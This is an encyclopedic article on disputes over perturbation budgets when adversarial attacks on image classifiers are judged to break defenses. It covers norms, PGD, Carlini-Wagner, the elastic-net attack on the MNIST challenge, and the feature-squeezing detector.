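# Disputes over perturbation budgets in breaks of adversarial defenses for image classifiers

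## What a perturbation budget is and what counts as breaking a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model err. Image classifiers are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the alteration that fools them can be too slight for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which are ways of training or modifying a classifier so that such alterations no longer change its answer.

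No defense can hold against every alteration. An attacker who could rewrite every pixel could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a classifier would then be right to answer "dog". A defense therefore needs a limit on how much an attacker may change an image, by a stated measure. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is written epsilon or ε. A typical claim is that a classifier still labels 46% of test images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Several well-known disputes over whether an attack defeated a defense are about the size of this budget.

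Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets: MNIST (small grayscale scans of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny changes to an image can greatly affect a neural network's output because neural networks behave enough like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n input values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the sum moves by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands.

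### Four ways to measure a change

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of pixel changes δ into one number. The general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with L1 and L2 as the cases p = 1 and p = 2. L-infinity is the limit as p grows, and L0, by convention, is a plain count of changed pixels. Take a greyscale patch of four pixels with brightness 100, 120, 140 and 160. One attacker turns it into 108, 116, 141 and 160. Another changes only the first pixel, from 100 to 109.

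| Norm | What it measures | Changes of +8, −4, +1, 0 | Changes of +9, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 3 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 13 | 9 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9 | 9 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 8 | 9 |

An L-infinity budget of 8 permits the change to three pixels and forbids the change to one. An L1 budget of 10 forbids the first and permits the second, and the two changes have the same L2 length. The norms diverge much further on whole images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets for the same images in its public ranking of defenses.

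None of these norms matches human vision closely. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, though they used three of them. Researchers still use these norms because they are exact and because most earlier work used them.

### The threat model

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker under which a defense is meant to hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that the assumptions should be written down because a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, either no experiment could refute a defense or a trivial one would.

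Epsilon and the norm are part of the attacker's capabilities. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", with access to the whole model, to "black-box", with little or no access to its inner workings. The goal can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the attack must produce one chosen wrong class. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, depends heavily on the goal. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which one team won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack fooled the competing defenses 78% of the time, and its targeted attack produced the chosen class 40% of the time.

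### Robust accuracy

Defenders usually state their claims as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For n test images x with true labels y and a classifier C,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

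where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The difficulty lies in the words "for all". Nobody can try every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note.

In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search does not prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

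### Attacks with a fixed budget

Some attacks take ε as given and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It uses the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to the right class. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step.

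Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the L-infinity version standard. That version runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
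4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where L is the loss, θ stands for the network's parameters and Π for the pulling back. On MNIST, with brightness running from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel that begins at 0.5 can end anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 and nowhere else.

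Their results illustrate the upper bound. They attacked the same MNIST network with increasingly strong searches, keeping ε at 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts.

A classifier's accuracy at a given budget can vary widely with the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an ImageNet classifier trained to resist one-step attacks. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, its accuracy was 73.9% against a one-step attack but 1.5% against the same attack repeated in small steps. Stating the budget therefore means little unless the attack is also named.

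### Attacks that look for the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack turns the question round. It has no ε, and it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The best-known example is the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, its L2 version minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

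Here Z holds the raw class scores that the network then converts into probabilities. The left-hand term penalizes distance, f measures how far the score of class t falls below the highest score among the other classes, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. If c is too small, the network still classifies the image correctly, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search, using 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimization steps each in their experiments. They also write every pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimize over w, which keeps brightness between 0 and 1.

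The setting κ (kappa) controls confidence. At κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by raising class t's score above its nearest rival's, so the result sits at the boundary between two classes. At κ = 20, the attack keeps gaining until class t leads by 20 points of raw score. An example with that lead is more likely to transfer, meaning that it also fools a second network the attacker never optimized against. Carlini and Wagner found that transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks came close to 100% at κ of about 20. Reaching that rate against a network with defensive distillation, a defense that retrains a network on another network's softened outputs, took κ = 40. A higher κ tends to require a larger perturbation, since requiring a bigger lead can never make the smallest sufficient perturbation smaller.

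Carlini and Wagner counted this kind of attack as a success whenever it produced the target class, however large the change. For randomly chosen target classes on CIFAR-10, their L2 attack succeeded on 100% of images with and without defensive distillation. The defense only increased the average distance, from 0.33 to 0.60. Whether 0.60 counts as breaking the defense depends on the perturbation budget, which the attack does not set.

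The distances can be converted into robust accuracy. An image with an adversarial example at distance 0.4 counts as an error at every budget of 0.4 or more, so one run bounds the accuracy at all budgets, and plotting those bounds gives an accuracy-versus-budget curve. Rounding can erase very small perturbations, because image files store brightness in whole steps. Carlini and Wagner therefore round their images first and count only the attacks that still succeed.

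### Adversarial training

The defense at the center of several disputes, adversarial training, builds the budget into the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the network on the perturbed versions and repeats. The method depends on PGD coming close to the true inner maximum. As evidence that it does, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Gradient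 search is therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, though one may still exist.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8. The networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the one used in training, but the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget exceeded its training value of 0.3. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that their ImageNet networks became robust only to the single ε used in training, and they recommended drawing a new value for each training image.

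### The customary budgets and their scales

By the time the disputes began, each collection of images had acquired its usual L-infinity budget.

| Images | Brightness from 0 to 255 | Brightness from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| ImageNet | 4 to 16 | 4/255 to 16/255 ≈ 0.016 to 0.063 |

The MNIST figure is so much larger because each pixel in those images means roughly "ink" or "no ink". Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25, argued that a classifier should therefore tolerate changes within a range 0.5 wide, or 0.25 either way, and noted that people read such digits without trouble. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3, and the rules of their public *mnist challenge* set the same limit. The CIFAR-10 figure of 8 comes from the same group.

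For ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes too small for an 8-bit image to record. Later work allowed much larger changes. Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 in 2016, and the 2017 competition drew a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random for each batch of images. Croce and colleagues used 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They took these thresholds from earlier papers, assuming that no change within them would alter an image's true class. These later budgets are conventions based on a rough argument about perception, and nobody derived them from measurements of what real attackers could do.

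Differences in scale cause needless confusion. The *cifar10 challenge* gives its limit as 8.0 on a 0-255 scale, others write 8/255, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write 0.031 and explain it as 8/256. These limits differ by only a small fraction of one brightness step. Other figures look comparable but are measured differently. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but on images first rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Athalye and colleagues divide their L2 distances by the number of pixels, so their 0.005 cannot be compared directly with the 0.5 in *RobustBench*.

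### Two complaints

A break, in the strict sense, is an attack that disproves a defense's claim under its stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues made it a rule that attacks count only if they stay within that model. Disputes arise when the attack and the claim use different perturbation budgets (ε).

Defenders complain that the attacker exceeded the budget. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, for example, Sharma and Chen deliberately relaxed the 0.3 limit of the MNIST contest, arguing that it discouraged attacks designed for other norms. A defender can answer that they never claimed the classifier was robust beyond that limit. Athalye and colleagues observe that imperceptible adversarial examples are often easy to find by violating a threat model, so they kept to the one each defense specified.

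Attackers complain that the defender claimed a budget too small to matter. Even an undefended network can withstand small enough changes. On an ordinary MNIST classifier, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack needed an average change of 0.13 to reach even the easiest wrong class, so the classifier would probably keep much of its accuracy in a test at 0.05.

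## The 2017 attack that exceeded the limit of the MNIST adversarial training challenge

In the summer of 2017, Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT invited the public to attack its adversarially trained MNIST network. Entrants to the *mnist challenge* received the training code and the network's architecture, but the group kept the weights secret until October. Entrants therefore had to compute their perturbations on another network and rely on them transferring to the secret one. Each entry was a file of perturbed versions of all 10,000 test images, in which no pixel could differ from its original value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group ran its secret network on the file and published its accuracy.

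The network held up well within that limit. The best transfer attack left it 92.76% accurate. After releasing the weights, the group opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks, where its own best attack left the network 89.62% accurate. Further entries over nearly four years lowered that figure by less than two points, to 88.00% in August 2021.

Sharma and Chen kept the contest's transfer setting but dropped its limit on pixel changes. The title of their 2017 paper originally began with "Breaking", but they had changed this to "Attacking" by the time they presented the paper at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference in 2018.

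### How the elastic-net attack works

Their method was the elastic-net attack (EAD), which Chen, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *EAD* (2017). It extends the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack by adding an L1 penalty. For an original image x₀ with p pixels and a chosen wrong class t, it solves

$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^p}\; c\cdot f(x,t)+\beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2$$

The function f, including its confidence setting κ, comes from the C&W attack. For an untargeted attack, f measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. β sets the weight of the L1 penalty, and with β = 0 the formula reduces to the C&W L2 attack.

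A small example shows why the L1 penalty concentrates the change in few pixels. Suppose an attacker must shift a class score by 1, and the first of two pixels affects that score three times as strongly as the second. The attacker can change the pixels by 0.3 and 0.1, or change only the first by 0.333. The squared L2 penalty is 0.10 for the first option and 0.111 for the second, so an L2 attack spreads the change over both pixels. The L1 penalty is 0.4 for the first option and 0.333 for the second, so an L1 attack changes only the stronger pixel. Squaring makes the penalty on tiny changes very small, so an L2 attack makes many of them. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate from the first hundredth of a change to the last, so an L1 attack leaves pixels with little effect on the score unchanged.

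Carlini and Wagner's trick of rewriting pixels with the tanh function worked poorly here, because the resulting images hardly responded to β. Chen and colleagues used an iterative method instead. Each round takes a gradient step on the other two terms of the formula, giving an intermediate image z, and then applies this rule to every pixel i:

$$[S_\beta(z)]_i=\begin{cases}\min(z_i-\beta,\,1) & \text{if } z_i-x_{0i}>\beta\\ x_{0i} & \text{if } |z_i-x_{0i}|\le\beta\\ \max(z_i+\beta,\,0) & \text{if } z_i-x_{0i}<-\beta\end{cases}$$

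The middle line resets a pixel to its original value if it has moved by β or less. The other two lines pull a pixel back by β if it has moved further, and keep it between black and white. After the last round, the attack picks the least distorted image among those that fooled the network used to compute them.

EAD can change an influential pixel all the way from black to white, so it is poorly suited to a contest with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. It did suit the transfer setting, though. Chen and colleagues had already found that examples computed on an undefended MNIST network fooled a defensively distilled one nearly 99% of the time, and Sharma and Chen later used EAD against feature squeezing too.

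### What the attack achieved

Sharma and Chen drew 1,000 random images from the MNIST test set. They computed perturbations on an ensemble of three undefended networks with the same architecture as Mądry's, reasoning that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They tested the altered images on the defended network. For comparison, they ran PGD at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the lowest budget at which it reached its highest success rate.

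The table gives the main untargeted results, with distances averaged over the successful examples. The last column is a rough estimate based on those averages. Any perturbation must change at least (L1/L2)² pixels, and an MNIST image has 784.

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Pixels changed (rough minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 190 |
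| C&W, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 | 200 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 50 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 | 70 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 0.999 | 100 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 | 420 |

All of these averages exceed 0.3, most by a wide margin. The effect of the L1 penalty is clearest at κ = 10. When Sharma and Chen raised β from 0.0001 to 0.01, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 39.9% and the average L1 distance fell from 23.5 to 19.2, while the largest single change grew from 0.49 to 0.80. The ensemble also had a large effect. With perturbations computed on a single undefended network, EAD succeeded on 11.8% of images at κ = 10 and 81.0% at κ = 50.

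EAD had a clearer advantage in targeted attacks. It produced the chosen wrong digit on 98.5% of images at κ = 50, compared with 92.9% for C&W and 68.5% for PGD at its best budget.

The images in the paper call for more caution than the table. Sharma and Chen set EAD images beside PGD images with the same average L-infinity distance of 0.8, and the EAD digits look much cleaner. To match that distance, they used κ = 10, at which EAD failed on six images in ten, whereas PGD succeeded on nearly all. They show no EAD images from κ = 50, where the total change is three times as large. They also ran no study in which people judged the images, so their claim of "minimal visual distortion" rests on their own inspection and on the L1 and L2 figures.

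EAD's L1 distance is still much lower than PGD's when their success rates are about equal, at 57.7 against 270.5. But PGD changes nearly every pixel by as much as its budget allows, without minimizing the total change, and a budget of 0.8 is more than enough to turn any image uniformly gray. C&W is a fairer comparison because it also minimizes distance. Against C&W at κ = 50, EAD's L1 distance is about a quarter lower and its L2 distance is slightly higher.

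### The case against the L-infinity limit

Sharma and Chen mainly criticized the contest's rule, which they called an unrealistic constraint on an attacker. They argued that L-infinity is a poor measure of what people notice. They observed that PGD noise at 0.3 is plainly visible but mostly fails to fool the network. EAD changes some pixels by 0.8 or more, yet its images looked cleaner to them. If they were right, the contest forbade some changes that were less noticeable than ones it allowed.

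They concluded that training against L-infinity perturbations alone cannot cover all the altered images that look like the original, and they suggested including L1 or L2 distances as well. They had chosen MNIST because alterations are hard to hide in simple grayscale digits, and they expected a method that worked there to carry over to color photographs.

What Mądry and colleagues had written gives the argument some support. They said they chose the set of permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, so it is fair to ask how well the L-infinity norm does so. They also acknowledged that more comprehensive notions of similarity were an important direction for future research.

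Later experiments with people back the criticism of L-infinity, but they give little support for replacing it with L1 or L2. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of adversarial images and concluded that the usual norms, including L2, do not correlate with human judgment. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a behavioral experiment on the smallest differences that people notice. None of the pixel norms tested matched people's judgments. The norm with p = 3 came closest, but its results still varied considerably.

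A change can be noticeable without altering what the picture shows. A few white dots beside a handwritten 4 are easy to see, but the digit is still a 4, and a classifier that answers "9" is wrong. A change to the digit itself matters more for judging a classifier, and neither the L-infinity distance nor a low pixel count shows whether one has occurred. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), 40 people looked at 100 MNIST images, half of them unaltered and half changed under an L0 or L-infinity measure. The changes were meant to make people see a different digit while the network's answer stayed the same. On the successful examples, the answers of networks that were more resistant to ordinary adversarial perturbations matched people's less often. A small change can therefore produce a different digit, and Sharma and Chen's data cannot rule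 out that some of EAD's successes are of this kind.

### The case for staying within the claimed budget

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry and his co-author Dimitris Tsipras, argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack must stay within a defense's stated threat model to break it. Their example is a defense that claims to resist L2 perturbations of length up to 1.5. To disprove this claim, an attacker must stay below 1.5 in L2. They call finding adversarial examples with an L-infinity distance below 0.1 "important and useful research", because it may reveal that the defense is of limited use in practice, but they do not count it as a break, since the defense never claimed to resist such perturbations. A footnote cites Sharma and Chen's paper as an example of work that explicitly steps outside the original threat model.

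Mądry later followed the same rule in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote. The paper circumvented thirteen published defenses within the threat models that the defenders had claimed.

The rule is right about what counts as a "break", and the first title was wrong to claim one. Sharma and Chen report no result that contradicts the claim at 0.3. Their closest results came from perturbations computed on a single undefended network at κ = 10. In three of those settings, the largest change to a pixel averaged less than 0.3, and the untargeted success rates were between 1.8% and 2.5%. The defended network misclassifies about 1.2% of MNIST images without any attack.

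But a rule about what counts as a break cannot show that a threat model is worth defending against. The defender chooses the threat model and can make a claim narrow enough to defend easily. Carlini and colleagues partly accept this. They describe threat models based on norms as highly limited, but defend them as well-defined problems to solve first, since a classifier that fails at them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. They also suggest that L0 may deserve more attention than L-infinity for inputs with only two possible values. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so by that advice, limiting the number of changed pixels would have been at least as natural for the contest as limiting the change to 0.3 per pixel.

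Other researchers also showed that the network resisted only a narrow range of changes to an image. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) cites Sharma and Chen as one source of a growing concern that the L-infinity threat model is "unrealistically weak". It lists other ways to defeat the MNIST defense, such as adding a constant to all pixels, rotating the image by 20 degrees before attacking it, or flipping five random pixels.

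*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) gave the released network its most thorough test, running many attacks directly on it. To find sparse changes, one attack adds random black and white dots to an image until the network errs, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the error remains. The median number of pixels changed was four, compared with nine for an undefended network. By this measure, adversarial training at 0.3 had made the network more fragile. The attack also needed far fewer pixels than EAD had used.

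The trained network's first layer probably explains this. Mądry and colleagues report in their appendix that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which acts as a brightness threshold. Raising a dark pixel by 0.3 leaves it below the threshold, so the change doesn't reach the rest of the network, but an increase of 0.8 or more passes through. EAD makes changes this large to a small number of pixels.

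Part of the dispute did fall within a claim the defenders had made. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted L2 perturbations and kept "quite good accuracy" even at an L2 budget of 4.5. At κ = 30, EAD fooled the network on 94.5% of images with an average L2 distance of 4.2. Individual examples vary around that average, but the two results are hard to reconcile. Sharma and Chen did not make this comparison, although it would have supported their first title better than anything they wrote about L-infinity.

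Schott and colleagues found a median L2 distance of 1.4 for the defended network and 1.1 for an undefended one. Mądry and colleagues' plot had implied more than 5 for the defended network. The discrepancy came from the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD, and Schott and colleagues also got a misleadingly high median of 4.8 when they ran a similar gradient attack. They got 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers instead of gradients.

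Mądry and colleagues had added that L2 changes of around 4 can mislead people as well. Their examples came from PGD and look different from EAD's, but the remark is another reason for a human study of the EAD images at κ = 30 and above.

### Accuracy beyond 0.3

Mądry and colleagues had already published a plot showing that the network's performance drops sharply just past 0.3, its training budget. Sharma and Chen did not claim to have discovered this failure, and wrote that poor performance against PGD above 0.3 was to be expected.

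Schott and colleagues' strongest combination of attacks left the network 88% accurate at a budget of 0.3. The median L-infinity distance was 0.34, so accuracy fell sharply, from 88% to 50%, as the budget grew by 0.04.

In their supplementary material, Sharma and Chen tried the obvious remedy of training at a larger budget. They used PGD at the same budget for training and testing.

| Budget | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under PGD |
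|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% |
| 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

They concluded that 0.3 is the largest budget at which this network can be trained successfully, which they found understandable because larger perturbations are clearly visible. The accuracy figures suggest a different explanation, that the network trained at larger budgets gives every image the same label. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones, so a network that always answers "1" scores exactly 11.35%. Another 1,028 are sevens, which accounts for the 10.28% at 0.7. No perturbation can change a constant answer, so accuracy is identical with and without the attack.

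At budgets of 0.4 and above, the networks could no longer tell digits apart. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure when they trained small networks against PGD at 0.3. Those networks predicted a single class, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate. Larger networks avoided the problem, but Sharma and Chen kept the network's size fixed as they raised the budget. Their table therefore shows that one training recipe failed at 0.4, but it doesn't show that every recipe would. The visibility of the perturbations played no part in the failure, because the training procedure doesn't measure what people can see.

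Schott and colleagues provided direct evidence that an MNIST classifier can withstand a budget of 0.4. They rounded every pixel to black or white, which removes any change of less than 0.5 to a pixel that was originally fully black or white and leaves only the gray pixels along the edges of strokes exposed. An ordinary network with this rounding and no adversarial training kept 64% accuracy at 0.3. They also added the rounding to a classifier of their own design, which learns a separate model of each digit's appearance and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. Its median L-infinity distance was 0.44, so it still classified more than half of the images correctly at 0.4 under every attack they tried. Gradients are hard to compute for this design, so a better attack might lower the median.

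The same measurements show that the contest's choice of 0.3 affected which defense looked stronger. Mądry's network leads Schott and colleagues' rounded classifier by 88% to 77% at that budget but trails it at 0.35.

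## Feature squeezing and attacks at higher strength

The *mnist challenge* had a published limit, so anyone could check that Sharma and Chen had exceeded it. Feature squeezing, a defense that Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi of the University of Virginia proposed in the same year, had no such limit. Two teams soon reported defeating it. The defenders objected that the first team's attacker was unbounded. The second team deliberately increased the strength of attacks that the defenders had already tested.

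### How the detector works

Feature squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject adversarial images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the idea that images hold more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers exploit the surplus. They remove detail in three ways. Reducing the color depth rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, and at one bit every pixel becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated dots. Non-local means averages small patches that look alike, even if they are some distance apart.

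The detector runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the image x as received, which gives a list of class probabilities g(x).
2. Make squeezed copies of the image. For MNIST, these are a one-bit copy and a copy smoothed with a 2 × 2 median window. For CIFAR-10, they are a five-bit copy, a 2 × 2 median copy and a non-local means copy.
3. Run the same classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original.
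5. Take the largest of these sums as the score, and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

With s₁, s₂ and so on for the squeezers, the score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_k \|g(x)-g(s_k(x))\|_1$$

The detector's score ranges from 0 to 2, and half the score is the share of probability that squeezing moves between classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only unaltered images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so the detector rejects an image if squeezing moves more than about 0.15 percentage points of probability. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.1402, which allows a shift of 57 percentage points. Squeezing a color photograph often changes the classifier's answer even without an attack, so a strict threshold would reject too many ordinary images.

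### Detection rates and the settings behind them

Xu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and attacked them with seven methods, some aimed at two different target classes. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Among the altered images that fooled the classifier, the detector caught 98.2% on MNIST and 84.5% on CIFAR-10. It wrongly rejected 4.0% and 4.9% of unaltered images.

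The table lists the main attacks with their average distances. The targeted attacks aim for the next class in order, so a 3 should be classified as a 4. JSMA is an older attack that changes a few influential pixels as much as the pixel range allows.

| Attack | MNIST L-infinity | MNIST L2 | MNIST detection | CIFAR-10 L-infinity | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 0.302 | 5.91 | 100% | 0.016 | 0.86 | 20.8% |
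| Iterated gradient sign | 0.302 | 4.76 | 97.9% | 0.008 | 0.37 | 55.0% |
| C&W L-infinity, targeted | 0.251 | 4.09 | 100% | 0.012 | 0.45 | 98.1% |
| C&W L2, targeted | 0.656 | 2.87 | 100% | 0.034 | 0.29 | 100% |
| C&W L0, targeted | 0.996 | 4.54 | 91.1% | 0.650 | 2.10 | 98.1% |
| JSMA, targeted | 1.000 | 4.33 | 100% | 0.896 | 4.95 | 83.7% |

Only the gradient-sign attacks here have a fixed budget. On MNIST, the budget was the customary 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.008 (about 2/255) for the iterated attack, a quarter of the customary 8/255, and about 4/255 for the one-step attack. The C&W attacks instead have a confidence setting, κ, which was 10.

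The CIFAR-10 average obscures how poorly the detector did against the one-step attack. The attack fooled the classifier on 85% of images, and the detector caught about a fifth of those, so roughly two thirds of all images were misclassified without being detected. An attacker who didn't know about the detector could therefore usually beat it with the simplest attack available, at half the usual perturbation budget.

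Xu and colleagues reported these figures and called for squeezers that handle such attacks better. They suspected that the gradient-sign attacks got through because they make larger changes than the C&W attacks. That fits the one-step attack, but the iterated attack made smaller changes than the C&W L-infinity attack by both measures and still got through far more often. The size of the changes may matter less than when an attack stops pushing. A gradient-sign attack keeps raising the loss as long as its steps and budget allow, while a C&W attack stops pushing once the wrong class leads by a set margin.

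The defenders, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), had already made a similar observation in a short note that May, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. They remarked that C&W attacks succeed by changing an image as little as possible, and that squeezing is so effective against them because the changes are so small. They ran the attacks at their default settings, apart from a lower limit on iterations. A simpler detector caught 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images but also rejected 20% of the unaltered ones.

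### The adaptive attack and the charge that it was unbounded

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one, starting with feature squeezing. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Their attack minimizes a C&W-style loss through two copies of the classifier at once, one given the image and the other its smoothed version. Rounding to black and white gives the attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value. So they left the rounded version out of the gradient, tested each candidate image on the complete detector, and restarted the search from several random points.

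The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for a classifier with no defense. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60, compared with 0.21. He and colleagues called these distances small, but they set no limit in advance.

They could answer their main question, whether combining squeezers makes a stronger defense, without setting a perturbation limit. In their conference slides, they judge a defense by whether an algorithm can still find adversarial examples and whether these need more distortion. Fooling the full detector took 23% more distortion than fooling rounding alone on MNIST and 36% less on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that combining the squeezers added little. They also concluded that feature squeezing "is not an effective defense". That conclusion does require comparing the distortion with some limit, since every defense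 fails if the distortion is large enough.

Xu and colleagues responded to the attack in the final version of their paper, for the NDSS security conference in 2018. Their slides for the talk label it "unbounded adversary". They argue in the paper that the attack's success rates do not usefully measure robustness, because an attacker who may change any pixel arbitrarily can always force an error, often with an image that people would find unrecognizable or suspicious. They ran He and colleagues' code against their own MNIST detector, clipped the perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than a chosen ε, and plotted the success rate for ε from 0 to 1.

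| Attacker's goal | Success with no limit | Success when clipped at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 1% |
| Next class | 44% | 0% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 0% |

The perturbation budget explains only the fall from 68% to 1%. Xu and colleagues attributed the rest of the fall, from 100% to 68%, to a different network and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had taken from an earlier version of the defense.

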